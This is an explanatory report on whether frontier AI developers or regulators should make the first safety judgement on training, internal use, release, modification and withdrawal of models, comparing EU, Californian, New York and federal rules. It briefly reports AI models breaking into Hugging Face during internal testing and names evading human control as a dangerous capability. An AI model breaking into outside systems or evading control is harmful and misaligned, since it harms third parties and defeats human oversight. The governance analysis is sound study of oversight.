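# Primary Responsibility for Frontier AI Safety Decisions Under External Review

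## The decisions at stake and the ways of sharing them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A company that builds one trains it, lets its own staff use it, sells access to it, alters it and sometimes takes it out of service. Before each step, somebody has to judge whether the step is safe enough. Today the company mostly makes that judgement itself. Governments, researchers and some of the companies disagree about whether this *first judgement*, which stands unless someone overturns it, should stay with the developer or pass to a national regulator. They also disagree about how closely a body that did not make the decision, such as an auditor, a court, the European Commission or an international organisation, should check it (*external review*).

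### Frontier models and how to measure them

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models whose dangerous abilities could put public safety at severe risk. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control. They chose the word "could" because a developer has to start testing before anyone knows what the model can do. They also conceded that the definition was too imprecise for legal use.

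Regulators can get a cruder measure earlier, from the amount of calculation used to train a model. In training, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model (its weights) until it predicts text well. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward signal when it succeeds. Engineers call the total calculation *compute* and count it in arithmetic operations. A *compute threshold* is a number of operations, such as 10²⁶, above which a model falls under some rule. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed using it as a first filter. But better data or algorithms can produce an equally strong model with less compute, so it is a rough guide to danger. OpenAI uses both approaches. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal compute thresholds, whereas its *Preparedness Framework*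 goes by what a model can do.

A *capability test* measures what a model can do. Testers may put virology questions to the model and compare its answers with those of experts. Or they may run an uplift trial, which measures the model's help by comparing novices who work on a task with the model to novices who work without it. These tests tend to understate the danger, because testers may prompt badly or the model may refuse questions that a determined user could coax it into answering. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that only seven of twelve company policies addressed this problem.

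### Five decisions, in order

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Adding the decisions that can follow release gives five: starting or continuing a training run, using the model inside the company, releasing it, changing it, and withdrawing it.

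A model that can run code or reach the internet can do damage while it is still in training. Partly for that reason, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Weeks earlier, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's own policy had committed it to a pause at that level.

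The next decision concerns internal use, which is easy to overlook because the public never sees it. OpenAI was testing its models in-house when they broke into Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who likened the case to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release, even though staff often get the most advanced systems first.

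A company can release a model to a few chosen customers, offer it to everyone through its own servers, or publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. Ball recounts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that in spring 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, judged its model Mythos too good at hacking for general release and shared it with a group of firms that used it to find and repair security holes.

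After release, the company keeps changing the model. It may train the model a little more on special material (fine-tuning), connect it to a web browser or a tool that runs code, loosen a filter, or open it to new users. None of these *post-training changes* needs a large new training run, and any of them can add to what the model can do in practice. Users add to it as well. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) noted that many abilities came to light only after release, when people found better prompts or combined a model with other software. A *material change* is one large enough that the earlier safety judgement may no longer hold.

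A company can withdraw a model only while it controls the copies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded it had to switch both models off for everybody, and that public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have made the models unavailable to everybody.

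### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Companies set out their reasoning about these decisions in two kinds of document. One is the *safety framework*, a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to each level of risk. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

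While a framework applies to every frontier model a company builds, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a single system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long written them. The writer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe and has to convince the reader otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what one might contain. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million. The sketch argues that the model is too weak to cause such an event even if it tried, because tests show that it crosses none of a list of red lines. The case holds only for a named system with named safeguards. It leaves a margin for a year's expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the model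 has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it is hard to see how red-line tests could support a figure as small as one in ten million. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful because engineers devised the method for mature technologies. A safety case also cannot rule out a hazard that its writer did not think of, so it may give readers a false sense of safety. It does, however, give an outside reviewer a chain of explicit claims to challenge.

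### Who judges, who reviews, who can enforce

People who say "the government should decide" may mean that it should approve every model in advance, check the company's work, or have the power to stop a company that makes a bad decision. These are separate roles, and different bodies can hold them. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it.

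Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the companies' voluntary cooperation and has no enforcement power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that this arrangement does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. The situation was nearly the reverse in the American order of June 2026. The Commerce Department could force a shutdown, but Rasser argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the risk, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

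Someone also has to set the safety threshold that a model must meet. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation, whereas AI companies mostly choose and apply their own thresholds. The British committee wants government, answerable to Parliament, to make the final decision on which risks society should accept. Developers could still make the first judgement on each of their models, provided they apply a threshold they did not choose.

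### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who judges first | Who reviews | Who can stop the step | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer alone | The company | Its own staff or board | The company | A cook tastes the soup and serves it to friends at home |
| Developer-first with outside review | The company | An auditor or public body, often afterwards | A regulator or court, where the law gives it the power | A restaurant opens each day on its own judgement, and a health inspector visits |
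| Regulator-first with court review | A public authority | A court | The authority, since the step stays barred until it agrees | A family needs planning permission to extend its house, and can go to court over a refusal |
| National regulators with supranational review | A national authority, or a developer under its supervision | A body above the national level | Usually the national authority, sometimes the body above it | A national anti-doping agency clears a sprinter, and the World Anti-Doping Agency contests the ruling |

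California has chosen a developer-first arrangement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, and that public bodies then verify their claims.

The familiar regulator-first model is drug licensing, which requires *prior approval*, meaning that a company may not sell a drug until the agency agrees. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, objects that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body to understand, and that such a body would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure. The United States has nonetheless moved some way toward prior approval. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers give the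 government access to models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objected that the review had no published criteria, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

A country does not have to pick the same row for all five decisions. It could require approval before a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can undo publication, and let the company judge small changes to a model on its own servers.

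### How hard a reviewer looks

The table does not show how much a reviewer will accept from the first judge without checking it. Lawyers use *deference* for the weight a reviewer gives the earlier decision and *standard of review* for the test the reviewer applies. An invented case shows how much depends on deference.

A company, Tern, has to rate how much its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It borrows its levels from Microsoft's framework. "Low" means that the model declines questions about such weapons or gives only information that is already public, and "Medium" begins where it gives an expert with doctoral training some help in developing a known threat. The model refuses most of Tern's 300 test questions and answers the rest from textbook material. Tern then runs a trial with sixty biologists who hold doctorates. Those using the model complete 34 per cent of a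 planning exercise correctly, compared with 29 per cent for those using only a search engine. Tern attributes the gap to chance and rates the model "Low". Tern's own framework requires it to test the version it will release, but it ran the trial on a version three weeks older.

A reviewer who makes a *full re-decision* asks whether the model is low risk, and gives Tern's answer no special weight. She brings in her own biologists, gets a copy of the model with its refusals removed, connects it to research tools and allows more time. If her model-assisted group now does fifteen points better than the group without the model, she rates the model "Medium", however careful Tern was.

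In a *reasonableness check*, the reviewer asks whether a competent developer with Tern's evidence could have concluded "Low". He checks whether Tern noticed the five-point gap, whether chance is a fair explanation for it in a trial of that size, and whether Tern ignored any contrary evidence. He may let "Low" stand even if he thinks "Medium" is the better answer.

In a *procedure check*, the reviewer asks whether Tern ran the tests that its framework requires, on the right version, and whether the right person signed the result. The reviewer does not assess the biology. Tern tested the wrong version, so the reviewer sends the rating back, even if "Low" was correct.

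On the same facts, then, one reviewer replaces the rating, another upholds it and the third returns it. The most thorough standard also takes the most time and expertise. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues observed that only a few government bodies may have the expertise to assess biological risks, and recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before release for the models of 2023. If the reviewer decided afresh on every model, the first judgement would also carry little weight. Checking procedure takes far less work, but a company can follow every step and still reach the wrong decision.

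Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines two of these standards. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final determination on risk. Outside reviewers may then receive the company's risk report nearly unredacted and comment publicly on how strong its reasoning is. This is close to a reasonableness check, except that the reviewers cannot overturn anything. The company has to commission this review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body alongside its board, asks for it, or when a report both covers a model past a high capability threshold and omits important information from the public version. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not review "substantive outcomes".

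In a 2024 self-assessment, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). A reviewer checking procedure would notice the delay, but only one who reran the tests could tell whether the missing techniques had hidden a dangerous skill. Anthropic judged that risk to be low.

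### How the question arose

The debate took its present shape in 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting duties so that regulators could see what companies were building, and a way of making companies comply. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. For compliance, they considered a supervisory authority with powers to punish, and licences for releasing a frontier model and perhaps for developing one. They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough.

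Later that year, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues set out a middle position. They held developers primarily responsible for the safety of their systems, but argued that policy should not rest on the developers' information alone, because tobacco companies had hidden evidence of harm for about fifty years. They also warned against relying entirely on outside checks, since Enron's auditors missed its fraud partly because they were not independent of its management.

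Licensing remained a proposal, and companies wrote their own rules. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve that had.

A company can also loosen voluntary rules that it wrote itself. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. The framework that replaced it treats the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot follow them alone, because a careful developer that paused while others raced ahead might leave the world less safe. It adds that third parties would ideally judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.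 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, prefers honesty about such limits to promises that a company would not keep, but notes that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting. When Anthropic made the change, California law already required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

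## What frontier AI laws and agreements say about who decides

The European Union and several American states have passed laws on frontier models, Congress has a bill before it, and six companies have signed an agreement with the White House. All these texts leave the first judgement with the developer, and none requires a regulator's approval before a company trains or releases a model. They differ over who sets the risk threshold, who checks the company's judgement, and what the checker can do if that judgement is bad.

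| Text | Who sets the threshold | Who judges that a model meets it | Who checks | What the checker can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, under a general legal duty to reduce systemic risks | The company | Outside evaluators whom the company appoints; the European Commission | The Commission can demand documents, test the model, have it restricted or withdrawn, and impose fines |
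| California's SB 53 | The company, in a published framework | The company | The state's emergency office and its Attorney General | The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company, in a published framework | The company | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General | The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
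| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | The company | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Report their findings |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | The company, within federal minimum rules and a legal test that benefits must outweigh risks | The company | A yearly auditor; a licensed verifier for the biggest companies; the Commerce Department | The verifier can recommend changes and raise the alarm; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency |
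| White House Accord (voluntary) | The company | The company | An external auditor; a committee of the company's board | Report to the board, with no legal penalty |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires companies that provide these models to test them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering.

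Article 55 does not set a limit on how much risk may remain. A company can fill that gap by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A signatory defines its own risk levels, decides which are acceptable, and must justify that decision in writing. It also commits to going ahead with a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable by that measure. Commission guidance lists the documents that go to the AI Office, its AI department. They include incident reports, the company's safety framework and a Model Report, which sets out the case for a particular model much as a safety case would. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the European market, so the AI Office normally gets the argument for a release after the company has decided on it.

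The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risk, in addition to their own staff, unless one of two exemptions applies. The first applies if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the signatory searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting twenty working days, and found nobody suitable. The second exemption could matter a good deal in biology, where qualified testers are scarce.

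Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed, though Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission in some other way that it meets them.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 91*, it may request a provider's documents and any further information it needs. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model. The office may also investigate a systemic risk directly, particularly after a warning from its advisory panel of independent scientists. Under an implementing regulation adopted in 2026, the Commission must specify how the provider should give access, which may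 be through an ordinary software connection or extend to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The strongest power is in Article 93, under which the Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent is more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

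The AI Office could use these powers to fully reconsider the "Low" biological risk rating that the invented company Tern gave its model. It could run its own tests and ask for stronger safeguards if it disagreed, but Tern would probably have released the model by then. The Act is also weaker on use inside the company. It governs models on the European market, and its preamble excludes a model that the provider uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

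### Why Brussels supervises these models directly

National authorities handle most other AI systems under the Act. If a hospital buys an AI diagnostic device, or an employer uses software to rank job applicants, a market surveillance authority in that country checks the product. This is often the body that already supervised products of that kind. For general-purpose models, the Act instead gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce, which according to its preamble makes the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* adds that such models can do many tasks and underlie many other products, in Europe and elsewhere.

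There are good practical reasons for the choice. If 27 national regulators each examined the same model, they would compete for the same few specialists and might reach different conclusions. Giving each company a single home regulator would put a heavy load on whichever country hosted its European office, as happened to Ireland with technology companies under the EU's data protection law.

The Commission is a supranational body, but in this field it reviews the company's own decision, not a national regulator's. The EU arrangement is therefore developer-first with outside review. The Court of Justice of the European Union is above the Commission and can cancel, reduce or increase its fines.

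### The first information requests

The Commission began with the mildest of its powers, the request for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who acts for model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than thirty companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, so the date of 29 August given in some accounts is too late. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

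Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Nemko Digital, a testing company, distinguishes the security requests from the copyright requests, which went to more than thirty companies. The number of companies that had to account for the safety of their models is therefore probably smaller than the headline figure.

The requests were a smaller change than they might seem. The European Commission had told providers that technical dialogues would remain its "first tool of choice" after August, and Mätzler calls its earlier approach very cooperative. A regulator that relies mostly on dialogue can learn a lot from willing companies. It is still unknown how the Commission would handle an unwilling one, because it has not yet used its power to order a model off the market.

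That would also test the AI Office's staff. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 people in five units, only one of them for AI safety. The other units had jobs such as promoting innovation and helping companies comply. Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The rule on independent experts lets the office use expertise its own staff lack, though the experts have to come from the same small pool that the companies recruit from.

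### California and the states that followed

California passed its frontier AI law after a stricter bill failed. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court might have had to decide whether a company's judgement was reasonable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the new bill "a very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

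SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. But the statute does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident or specify which test result should stop a release. Instead, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses and how it applies them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes this part of the law as a duty to be more transparent about how companies define and assess catastrophic risk.

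Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the other main duties. The company must publish a report before it offers a new frontier model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to the digest on CalMatters, the assessments cover use inside the company, so California gets some information about the decision to use a model internally, which the European rules largely miss. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

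The Office of Emergency Services collects these reports but cannot test a model or order a company to withdraw one. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

If Tern were large enough for SB 53 to apply, the Attorney General could not challenge where it drew the line between "Low" and "Medium", because Tern chooses its own levels. Nor would the law provide a way to test whether the rating was correct. The Attorney General could act on Tern's test of the wrong version, however, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

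New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that replaced the ban with disclosure duties close to California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual fifteen days. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act's rules take effect in January 2027.

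Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. Two Californian measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, addressed who may act as an auditor. In its 2025 drafts, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence against some injury claims. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek outside review voluntarily, but it would also have made lenient certifiers attractive to careless companies. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, provided for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

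### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for dividing these roles is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would leave the first judgement to the company, subject to public rules and outside review.

Congress, a new federal official and each company would share the job of setting the threshold. Congress would define the goal, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Each company would choose the thresholds that mark a dangerous ability, within those requirements.

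Because the goal weighs benefits against risks, it sets no fixed limit on risk. A company that expected its model to cure several cancers could defend a risk that would be far too high for a model that writes advertisements. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case instead sets an acceptable yearly chance of disaster, whatever good the model might do. Benefits are also easier to exaggerate than to check before release, and the bill leaves the method of estimating them to later rules and to the reviewers.

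Two kinds of outsider would check the company's work. The first is an auditor that would examine each year whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework. The audit would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor could have no financial interest in the company, and its fee could not depend on the result. A procedural check like this would catch Tern's use of the wrong version.

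Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge both whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and whether the company followed them. It could see unredacted records and interview staff, and its review would cover models used only within the company. It would report at least every six months.

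If the report was adverse, the verifier would send its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would then have fourteen days to describe what it had done or intended to do about them, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that was adequate. The company would have to send the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary within thirty days of the original report.

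The verifier could not order the company to do anything. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report, but it does not generally require companies to adopt the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules would largely determine how much the bill binds companies. Until they exist, a company that rejected its verifier's advice might break no rule, although the government would know about the rejection.

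Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The bill would leave no other federal way to restrict a model on these grounds.

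Under this bill the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, and prove it again every 90 days, whereas in drug licensing the company has to prove that its product is safe. A company could not develop or run a frontier model without a current registration, but registration requires names, owners, addresses and a fee, and involves no judgement about the model.

The bill would give verifiers mixed incentives. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to document problems. But the bill would also shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and each company would choose its own verifier from the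 licensed ones. To limit the risk that verifiers favour the companies that choose them, the bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report on verifiers' independence by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

### Where the bill stands

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and that it was still there in September. Since then the argument has centred on *preemption*, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so a federal law could remove the state rules that already bind companies.

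Preemption of state rules had been disputed from the start. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year ban on state rules, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argued for the states at a panel in December, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that companies need a single national approach and that small businesses suffer most from conflicting rules.

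On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn the ban into a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had not yet appeared. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. They add that the new version would require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

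OpenAI supports the idea of mandatory outside assessment but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support matters because companies had until then mostly offered to arrange their own audits.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the accord has four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then tests the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

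The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The signatories did not settle who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test, or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. A company could therefore hire a friendly firm, keep the findings private and still say it had honoured the agreement.

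The Accord also leaves the board committee's powers vague. For example, it does not specify whether the committee must delay a release if an auditor reports a serious fault a week beforehand. The Accord's signatories agreed that it may make sense to write its steps into law over time, and the National Law Review sees more value in it as a model for legislation. The FRONTIER Act would fill two of the gaps by requiring auditors to show competence and companies to publish at least a redacted report.

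### "Trust but verify" and the charge that companies write their own test

Supporters of California's approach call it "trust but verify", a phrase from the report of Newsom's expert group. Ziosi and a dozen co-authors give the fullest defence in their study for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave the public exposed to serious harm. In their view, a disclosure law avoids this dilemma because companies start managing risks at once and their reports supply the evidence for better rules later.

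Critics reply that such a law lets the company write its own safety rules and judge whether it has followed them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. The scores depend on the principles chosen, so they prove little by themselves, but the analysis raises a fair question about whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who founded the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that companies probably will not take strong enough measures unless government steps in.

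The criticism is strongest where a company can change its own risk threshold. If Tern set the threshold for "Medium" high enough, it could publish truthful reports for years without reaching the level at which it had promised to act. California law would let a company raise that threshold later, as long as it published the change and a justification within thirty days. Such reports are also hard to compare, since two companies may use the same word for different levels of danger, and they contain evidence only on the risks that somebody thought to test.

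Defenders have a good argument for not writing detailed tests into law. A legislature that had done so in 2024 might well have concentrated on whether chatbots answer dangerous questions. By late 2026, Ziosi et al. (Carnegie) note, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act because it would license bodies to judge whether a framework is adequate without fixing technical standards in the statute. The National Law Review likewise predicts that a duty to have effective, independently tested controls will stay relevant longer than a rule about how to build a model.

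But none of this shows that the company should also decide how much danger the public must accept. Lawmakers could set an acceptable level of risk and let experts choose how to measure it, revising the methods as models change. The FRONTIER Act would go part of the way by weighing benefits against risks and setting federal minimum requirements. SB 53 does neither, though the case for gathering evidence doesn't rule out either one.

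The "verify" half of the Californian scheme is also limited, because SB 53 provides no auditor and no right to test a model. To check on companies, the state relies largely on their own reports and on employees willing to speak up. The Carnegie authors accept that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its evaluation capacity, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

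Some of the people who worked on the study have since taken jobs with the parties it concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI. Another co-author now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. These moves don't make the study's argument wrong. The first real evidence on whether it is right should come from the office, which from January 2027 must publish a yearly, anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary will help to show whether companies report their failures. It will contain much less about models that came close to a threshold without causing an incident, or about where companies set their thresholds.

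## Theories of who should judge first

The people best able to tell whether a new model is dangerous usually work for the company that hopes to profit from it. A regulator has no stake in the release but knows less about the model. Most arguments about who should judge first concern which of these problems is worse and whether some arrangement could avoid both.

### The case for the developer

One argument for letting developers judge first is that they know more about their models. A developer's engineers chose the training data, watched the model improve over months and can rerun a doubtful test the same afternoon. An official who receives the finished model has a few weeks to learn what they already know. Coglianese and Lazer (2001), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied rules that shift discretion from the regulator to the regulated company. In the 2003 journal version, they argue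 that such rules put decisions with those who know most about the risks, and that managers are more likely to follow rules they wrote themselves. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asks for binding regulation of his own company, Anthropic, but he too accepts that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, which he calls the Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

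But a company that knows about a danger may not act on it or tell anyone. Coglianese and Lazer accept this and assume that firms have no motive to pay for public benefits or to reveal what they know about the effects of their behaviour. Defenders of developer-first rules reply that a government can force a company to disclose its knowledge far more cheaply than the government can rediscover it, which is true as long as somebody can tell when the disclosure is incomplete.

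The second argument is speed. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports the objection of Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. He predicts queues of models awaiting approval, like the queues for driving licences at the DMV, a state office, while China accepts no such constraint. Delay can also reduce safety, because a company that needed approval for every change would have to wait to repair a flaw it already knew how to fix.

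Fortune answered in a headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) calls the idea that China does not regulate AI a caricature. Chinese rules require security assessments for generative AI services that could sway public opinion. A national standard also requires test banks of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. These rules are largely about content, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would hold back a model for being too good at hacking.

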